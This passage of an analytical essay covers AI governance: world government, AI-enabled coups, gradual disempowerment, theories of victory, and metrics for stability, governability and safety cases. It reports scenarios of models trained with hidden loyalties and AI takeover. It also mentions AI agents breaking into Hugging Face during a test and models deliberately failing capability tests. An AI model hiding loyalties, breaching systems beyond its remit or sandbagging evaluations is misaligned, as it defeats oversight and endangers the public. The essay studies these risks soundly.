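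A singleton could end arms races because nobody would be left to race against. But if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. Today a badly governed country may lose people to its neighbours, copy their better ideas or be defeated by them, but a singleton would have no neighbours. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the similar point that individuals could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, which would preserve some chance to compare societies and to leave a bad one.

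No outside power could force a singleton to obey a law, so its accountability would have to come from within. Citizens would need a way to replace the people in charge while the order continued, as voters do in a democracy. Courts would need the power to overrule those people. The systems that enforce the law would have to obey the courts even against the government, because elections would mean little if the automated police obeyed only the president.

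Bostrom proposes a safeguard for surveillance called structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. Requiring more consents makes abuse less likely, but it also makes the system more likely to be unavailable in a real emergency. Suppose each of five key-holders has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 10 percent chance of failing to respond in a real emergency.

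| Consents required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that an emergency response fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five key-holders to consent makes both failures unlikely, but only if they decide independently. If one party appoints all five and they always act together, the chance of abuse returns to 10 percent, no matter how many consents are required. The safeguard therefore depends mostly on who chooses the key-holders and who can dismiss them.

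### Seizing power with AI

A country can lose governability while its parliament still meets and its streets stay calm. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could take over with far less help than past plotters needed. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse, the plotters would need only to control the AI systems.

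The report describes several ways to seize power using AI. A head of government could have military AI built to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to hide a secret loyalty, which the model might then pass on to systems it helped build. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

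The proposed defences include audits for hidden loyalties, rules requiring military AI to follow the law, and giving more than one branch of government access to the best systems. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the threat convincing but notes that there has been little empirical work on it. Nobody yet knows how well an audit would detect a loyalty that a skilled developer had tried to hide.

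### Displacing people slowly

People could also lose control without anybody plotting to take it, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, those who run firms and governments would have less reason to consider what people want.

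The process could be entirely legal, with competition pushing firms to hand more and more decisions to AI. A government that drew its income from AI companies would rely less on taxes from workers and might listen to them less. The changes could reinforce each other, as wealthy AI-run firms lobbied for laws that made it easier to replace people. Citizens would still vote, but officials might be unable to run the country without systems that nobody understood well enough to correct.

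Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, since rulers who live on oil revenue have often been able to ignore their subjects. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it remains a democracy despite its enormous oil wealth. People might likewise keep their influence if they secured voting rights, shares in AI wealth and trustworthy AI advisers before their labour lost its value. The comparison is limited because even an oil state needs human police, and a state with advanced AI might not.

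A court that acted in time could punish the culprits behind a coup, but there may be no culprits if machines slowly displace people. The remedy for slow displacement therefore has to be limits on what people hand over to machines, and those limits are hard to keep while competitors ignore them.

### Stability as a stage on the way

Some philosophers avoid the choice between chaos and a frozen order by treating stability as a means to something better. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord calls for existential security, a condition in which the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through the next 10,000 years. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 2 percent. Such security needs protections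 that keep improving for a very long time.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* discusses Ord's view that a tyranny nobody can escape would be a loss of humanity's potential. By that standard, an order that avoided extinction by making oppression permanent would still lose that potential. Ord proposes that once humanity is safe, it should enter a "long reflection", a period in which people thoroughly debate what kind of future they want before doing anything irreversible.

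The economist Robin Hanson objects that somebody would have to stop everyone else from acting while the debate went on. A world government strong enough to do this for centuries might never give up that power, and the pause could become the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. This is a serious problem for any version of the pause that holds back most change, but less so if it forbids only a few irreversible acts.

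The philosopher William MacAskill has a similar aim, which he calls viatopia. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* describes it as a temporary state of society from which people can guide themselves towards a nearly ideal future. MacAskill does not try to specify that future, but asks how widely power should be shared on the way there and which decisions people should postpone.

MacAskill gives a numerical reason for looking beyond survival. His essay series for Forethought, *Better Futures*, separates the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century from the expected value of the future if it does. Suppose the probability is 80 percent, and a surviving world can expect to achieve 10 percent of the best possible value. The product is 8 percent. Removing all danger to survival would raise it to 10 percent, and so would improving the expected future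 from 10 to 12.5 percent. The comparison does not show which improvement is easier, and MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people may be unable to deliberately improve the far future. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reply in *Beyond existential risk* that people can do so by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

### Can safety and openness to change go together?

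Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made through processes it had endorsed in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Existing constitutions partly work this way. Germany's legislature can amend most of the Basic Law by a two-thirds majority, but no majority may abolish the protection of human dignity or the democratic order. Keeping the world open to change might similarly require a few permanent rules that prevent anyone from locking in their own values.

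The rules could be narrow but still require broad powers to enforce, depending on the technology. As long as dangerous systems need large data centres, inspectors can enforce a limit without looking into anybody's home. If later methods let people build equally dangerous systems on ordinary computers, enforcement would start to resemble the freedom tag. Safety and openness are therefore easier to combine while dangerous work remains expensive and concentrated.

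Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first if possible. Delaying the spread of a dangerous method by a few years could give engineers time to find a defence that makes mass surveillance unnecessary. But somebody must judge early on which technologies are dangerous, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that such judgements will often be wrong.

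### Who decides what counts as stable?

Powerful states tend to see threats to their own position as threats to order. After defeating Napoleon, the European great powers avoided a general war for decades. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia also claimed the right to reverse revolutions that endangered other states. Austrian troops crushed a constitutional government in Naples the next year, and France did the same in Spain in 1823. The great powers kept a fairly stable peace partly by denying the people of Naples a constitutional government.

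Even an order designed to allow change can favor its founders' interests. MacAskill compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which set up a process for making decisions and left later generations to choose the outcomes. But no women or enslaved people were delegates. The delegates shielded the slave trade from constitutional amendment until 1808, and they barred any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

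A government with a lead in AI could call any attempt to catch up destabilising, while a government that is behind could say the same of chip controls. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, urges scholars to state their moral assumptions and to make judgements about risk more democratic. By the same reasoning, the people who would live under an AI agreement should have a say in which dangers justify it. This would probably slow negotiations, and a fast-moving danger might not allow the time.

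An expiry date is one way to let outsiders reopen the terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty first ran for 25 years. When it came up for renewal in 1995, states without nuclear weapons obtained new promises on disarmament and a test ban. In return, they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and so lost the leverage that future renewals would have given them. An AI agreement renewed for fixed terms would give weaker states a regular chance to bargain, but the agreement could also collapse at each renewal, restarting the race.

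## How could anyone tell whether these goals are being met?

A government that says it wants a stable and governable outcome should be able to describe that outcome and explain how it plans to reach it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI governance, calls such a plan a theory of victory, a term from warfare. People also need a way to check along the way whether the plan is working.

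### Theories of victory

A theory of victory combines an endgame, the state of the world the plan aims for, with a strategy for reaching it. Convergence Analysis says that in an acceptable endgame, the danger that AI destroys humanity's future must be negligible for a very long time, and people must still be free to choose a different course later. The strategy must be plausible and include actions for somebody to take, which rules out hoping for luck. The theory should also work whether AI improves quickly or slowly and whether it is easy or hard to control, so it may be a set of conditional plans.

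Bertrand Russell proposed a theory of victory for nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima. In his endgame, an international authority would have the sole power to make atomic bombs. His strategy was for the United States to use its temporary monopoly to insist on disarmament almost everywhere else, and he thought any wars this required "would be brief". Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he rejected Russell's strategy. He thought defeating the Soviet Union would take a ground invasion and leave Western Europe in ruins.

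Convergence Analysis discusses three theories for AI without choosing among them.

| Theory of victory | Endgame | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI moratorium | An international agreement stops development beyond a set limit | Every capable state has strong reasons to break it |
| AI leviathan | One well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, keeps everyone else from building dangerous AI | People may be unable to correct a mistake in its design |
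| Defensive acceleration | Protective uses of AI stay ahead of harmful ones | It is often unclear in advance which technologies will favour defence |

The security standard is looser than it sounds. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 500 every year, the expected time is 500 years, but there is an 18 percent chance of catastrophe within a century. At 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance within a century is 2 percent.

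The list leaves out a stable balance between rivals, and one commenter on the essay suggested adding a world in which a few powers manage to avoid conflict. Another replied that no such balance would last more than a few years while machines kept getting more intelligent. That is a strong objection to a balance of power as a final state, but a weaker one to using it to gain time. If the reply is right, governments would have to keep measuring stability, because each new generation of AI could upset the balance.

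What officials should measure depends on which plan they favor. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine broad plans and gives each a subjective rating for feasibility and for the risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all nine. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable in plans that try to preserve a balance of power, so officials can't call a growing lead progress until they decide which outcome the country wants.

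### What could rival camps accept?

People who want different long-term outcomes from AI may still agree on what to avoid. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs two things before it can enjoy the benefits of AI. The first is a way for humans and AI to coexist in which humans keep meaningful agency, the capacity to direct their own lives. The second is a global security architecture that keeps competitors stable enough to build the first. Someone who wants fast progress and someone who fears extinction could both accept these requirements.

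Rival governments might accept it too. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the report at Fudan University, singles out its claim that both the United States and China want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". The translation doesn't commit Beijing to anything. The two governments could also accept the phrase but mean different things by it, since a state can keep its self-determination while its citizens lose theirs.

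The formula doesn't specify how much agency is "meaningful" or how much stability is "enough". To decide, governments need questions they can answer with evidence.

### Measuring stability

Nuclear analysts can estimate what a country would gain from a first strike by comparing how badly it would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) made this comparison for the superpowers and found no undue instability in the forces of the time. It also found that just cutting the number of weapons does little for stability and may reduce it, because the types of weapon and how they are based matter more.

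Suppose each country has 50 missiles with ten warheads apiece, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a missile. The attacker could then use 100 warheads to destroy all 500 of the other country's. If each country instead put its 500 warheads on 500 separate missiles, the attacker would need 1,000 warheads, twice as many as it has. A treaty that counted only warheads would not distinguish between these two arrangements.

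No comparable public calculation appears to exist for AI. Analysts would have to estimate how many months an attack would set a project back and how much those months were worth, and their worth depends on whether AI can give a decisive advantage. Analysts could at least rerun the nuclear calculation with autonomous weapons included.

**How much warning is there?** One way to express warning is as spare time:

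spare time = time until the rival's advantage is usable − time to notice it − time to respond

If a rival needs 12 months to develop a dangerous capability, and a country takes five months to notice and four to respond, the country has three months to spare. If AI halves the rival's development time to six months, the country's response comes three months too late. A government that expects to be too late has reason to act on suspicion alone.

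No public measure of warning time seems to exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting where experts and members of Congress discussed possible warning signs of more general and autonomous AI.

**How fast can a lead grow?** This question has the best data. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year.

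A steady seven-month gap suggests that the leader isn't pulling away. But it describes the past, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that AI could begin to speed up its own development in a feedback loop. A gap that widens over several releases in a row would be the warning sign.

**Do rivals judge each other correctly?** Stability depends on what leaders believe as well as on their weapons. Comparing leaders' statements with test results gives a rough check on those beliefs. Donald Trump, for example, put the American lead at a year or more, well above the average lead Epoch AI found. A regular, confidential survey of officials in both countries would be better, but none seems to exist.

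### Measuring governability

**Can outsiders see what companies are building?** *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

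The fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies that year. But some of it reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index also covers companies' flagship models, but the most dangerous system may be one that only its developer has used. Disclosure laws only partly address this problem. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and it applies the framework's risk assessments to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases. There is no public index of what inspectors can see inside laboratories.

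**Who can order a halt?** Lawyers can answer this by reading statutes and contracts. In the United States, the company has that authority for most training runs. OpenAI itself paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Three weeks later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules.

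**How long does a halt take, and has anyone tested it?** A halt should be timed from the moment something goes wrong. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest break-in, so even if an official could have stopped the model within an hour of hearing about it, the total delay would have been about three months. There appears to be no public record of a government drill requiring a leading developer to shut down a frontier model. In a good drill, the organisers would give no notice, time the shutdown until the last copy stopped, and check whether the hospitals and banks that used the model could keep operating.

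A government could show whether companies can contest halt orders by publishing how many they appealed, how long the courts took and how many orders the courts reversed. Nobody seems to collect these figures for AI. Appeals needn't delay a halt if the law requires the company to stop first and guarantees it a hearing within days.

These questions still assume that people make the decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, suggest tracking how many humans belong to decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. On a committee of five that decides by majority, three people can outvote two AI systems. If a third AI system replaces one of those people, the AI systems can decide without any human votes. The human share falls from 60 to 40 percent, the same drop as when the second AI system replaced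 a person, but this time the people also lose control of the committee.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could return decisions to people. A hospital, for instance, could try running one ward without AI for a weekend. But counting the people who make decisions can miss a loss of control. Boudreaux warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency, and that AI could come to shape all the options they choose from. A committee with a human majority would then pass a test based on that count while choosing among proposals that machines had written.

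### Measuring resilience

The most familiar figure is a count of AI incidents. Caixin Global (2026) reports a total of 362 in a machine-written digest of Stanford's latest AI Index. A count gives the same weight to a foolish chatbot answer as to a power cut. It can also rise because people have become better at noticing incidents.

A better measure would combine the damage with the time to recover:

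lost service = share of service lost × time until recovery

Disruptions could be measured by how much work is lost. A hospital that a cyberattack leaves at half capacity for four days loses two days' work. A hospital that runs at 90 percent for a month loses three, although the disruption looks milder. Electricity companies already report a similar measure, the average number of minutes a year that a customer goes without power. There seems to be no equivalent for AI incidents, and such a measure would need to count deaths and injuries separately.

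### Two invented worlds

In the first world, one country leads by a year. Its regulator has inspectors in every laboratory. It can halt any training run and rehearses doing so every few months. Companies can appeal to the courts. Foreign governments can't see inside the laboratories, and there is no channel for warning them about incidents.

In the second, two countries are almost level. They have a working channel for AI incidents, but neither government inspects its companies.

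| Question | One country a year ahead | Two near-equal countries |
|---|---|---|
| What would a first strike gain? | The rival might avoid permanent inferiority | The attacker might lead for some months |
| How much warning is there? | Little for the rival | Some for accidents, little for breakthroughs |
| How fast can a lead grow? | Quickly, if AI speeds up the leader's research | Quickly, if one side automates research first |
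| Do rivals read each other correctly? | The rival has to guess | Better about accidents than about plans |
| Can outsiders see what companies build? | The leader's inspectors can | Only what companies publish |
| Who can order a halt? | The regulator | The companies |
| How long does a halt take? | One day, in regular drills | Nobody knows |
| Can anyone contest it? | Yes, in the leader's courts | There is no public order to contest |
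| How bad is an incident, and how quick is recovery? | Early detection limits harm at home, but foreigners get no warning | Late detection makes both worse |

The first world does well on governability, at least for the leader's own citizens, but its weakness is the rival's fear. Suppose the leader's advantage will be usable in 12 months, and the rival needs eight months to notice and six to respond. The rival is two months short, so it may attack on the basis of a rumour. If the leader admitted foreign inspectors who cut the time to notice to two months, the rival would have four months to spare. But the inspectors would also learn where sabotage would do the most damage.

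In the second world, neither country need fear that it is far behind, but both are tempted to rush. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how the gap between two states and the risk of catastrophe affect their choices, and finds that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are level. As in RAND's model of the race, whether they would accept a shared pause depends on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the advantage of coming first. The incident channel would do little to bring about a pause, because it carries news of accidents but no proof that anyone has stopped. That news depends on companies noticing their own accidents, so weak domestic oversight also makes the channel less useful to the other country.

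The first world is probably easier to repair. Its leader could spend a few months on inspections and assurances and still be ahead. In the second, a government that made its companies wait 90 days might lose the lead to its rival, so both governments would have to act together. But the first world's leader feels no pressure to be generous, and it may never think its lead is large enough to give any of it up.

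### Where the goals pull apart

A measure that improves one answer in the table can worsen another. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that both superpowers could have missile defences capable of stopping an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without upsetting first-strike stability. The first phase of the planned American defences seemed to exceed that level. Stopping ten warheads is enough to handle an accident, and a system that can stop hundreds could also absorb the weakened retaliation of an enemy that had just lost most of its missiles. Resilience to AI incidents may also become destabilising past some level, and a network hardened enough to let an army keep fighting after any cyberattack might exceed it.

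Governability can also conflict with resilience. A single switch that stops every copy of a model allows a quick halt, but an enemy who gained control of the switch could shut down every service that relies on the model.

Combining the answers into one score would hide such conflicts. In *Structuring Analysis to Support Future Decisions about Nuclear Forces and Postures*, Davis (2011) recommends judging nuclear forces against five separate objectives, including strategic stability, crisis stability and risk control. An AI scorecard should also keep its results separate, because excellent hospital backups can't compensate for a rival that is about to attack.

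### What can mislead

Different tests give very different estimates of the US lead over China in AI. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind the best American ones, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The scores came from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model got 81.1 and Anthropic's best got 83.4. By late November, on another index, the leading American model scored 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47, a difference of 28 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New models had come out in between, and the second index had recently changed its method.

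Tests also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. Systems that score 98 and 99 percent look almost equal, though the second makes half as many mistakes and might do far better on harder problems. A government that relied on such a test could believe its rival had caught up when its own lead was growing.

Gaps in months are hard to measure because companies release models at intervals, so a rival's score usually falls between two of the leader's, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the leader scored 50 in January and 60 in July, and the follower scores 55 in October. The follower is nine months behind the January model but only three months behind the July model. Drawing a straight line between the leader's two scores gives a gap of six months. Scaling01 prefers the smooth line, which seems sensible,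 though it compares the follower with a hypothetical model.

When companies report on themselves, the figures can reflect the effort they put into reporting as much as their conduct. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't. Companies publish many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so a high score may be partly due to memorized answers. Public rankings also can't include models that a company or an army keeps secret.

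More accurate measurements of the US lead over China won't encourage restraint if no lead would ever be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and no one had a clear answer. She argues that many Americans see China as catching up even though evaluations consistently put its models behind. In her view, they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. She probably underrates their worry that the tests miss something important, since the tests do have the faults described above.

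Once a measure becomes a target, people may also meet it without serving its purpose. If a law required companies to halt a model within 24 hours, a company might cut off its customers on time but keep running the model for internal research. Inspectors would need to check for the behaviour the rule was meant to stop, as well as the reported number.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer has to explain why the evidence supports that claim. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

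Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, and its evidence is that the model failed 200 hacking tasks. To connect the evidence to the claim, the developer must show that the tasks were as hard as real attacks, that the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, and that the model wasn't failing on purpose. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI template for moving straight from evidence to claim. A regulator who sees the full argument can dispute any part of it, which is much harder to do with a test score alone.

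Feakins and colleagues mainly object to how late AI developers write their safety cases. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI developers mostly write theirs when they are about to release a model, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests without a crash are only part of the case. The incidents of July 2026 support their objection, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when a safety case that covered only release would not have applied.

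Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the whole method. He thinks it makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that merely justifies what the company already wanted to do. Feakins and colleagues share the worry but think the remedy is a proper safety case, in which developers identify hazards and gather evidence about them from the start. That would help, but developers would still be judging their own work unless someone independent could reject the case.

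Even a very good safety case covers only one system and its setting. A company can't show from its own records that a foreign government has no reason to attack or to rush. Governments would have to make that argument themselves, and much of the evidence would have to come from their rivals.
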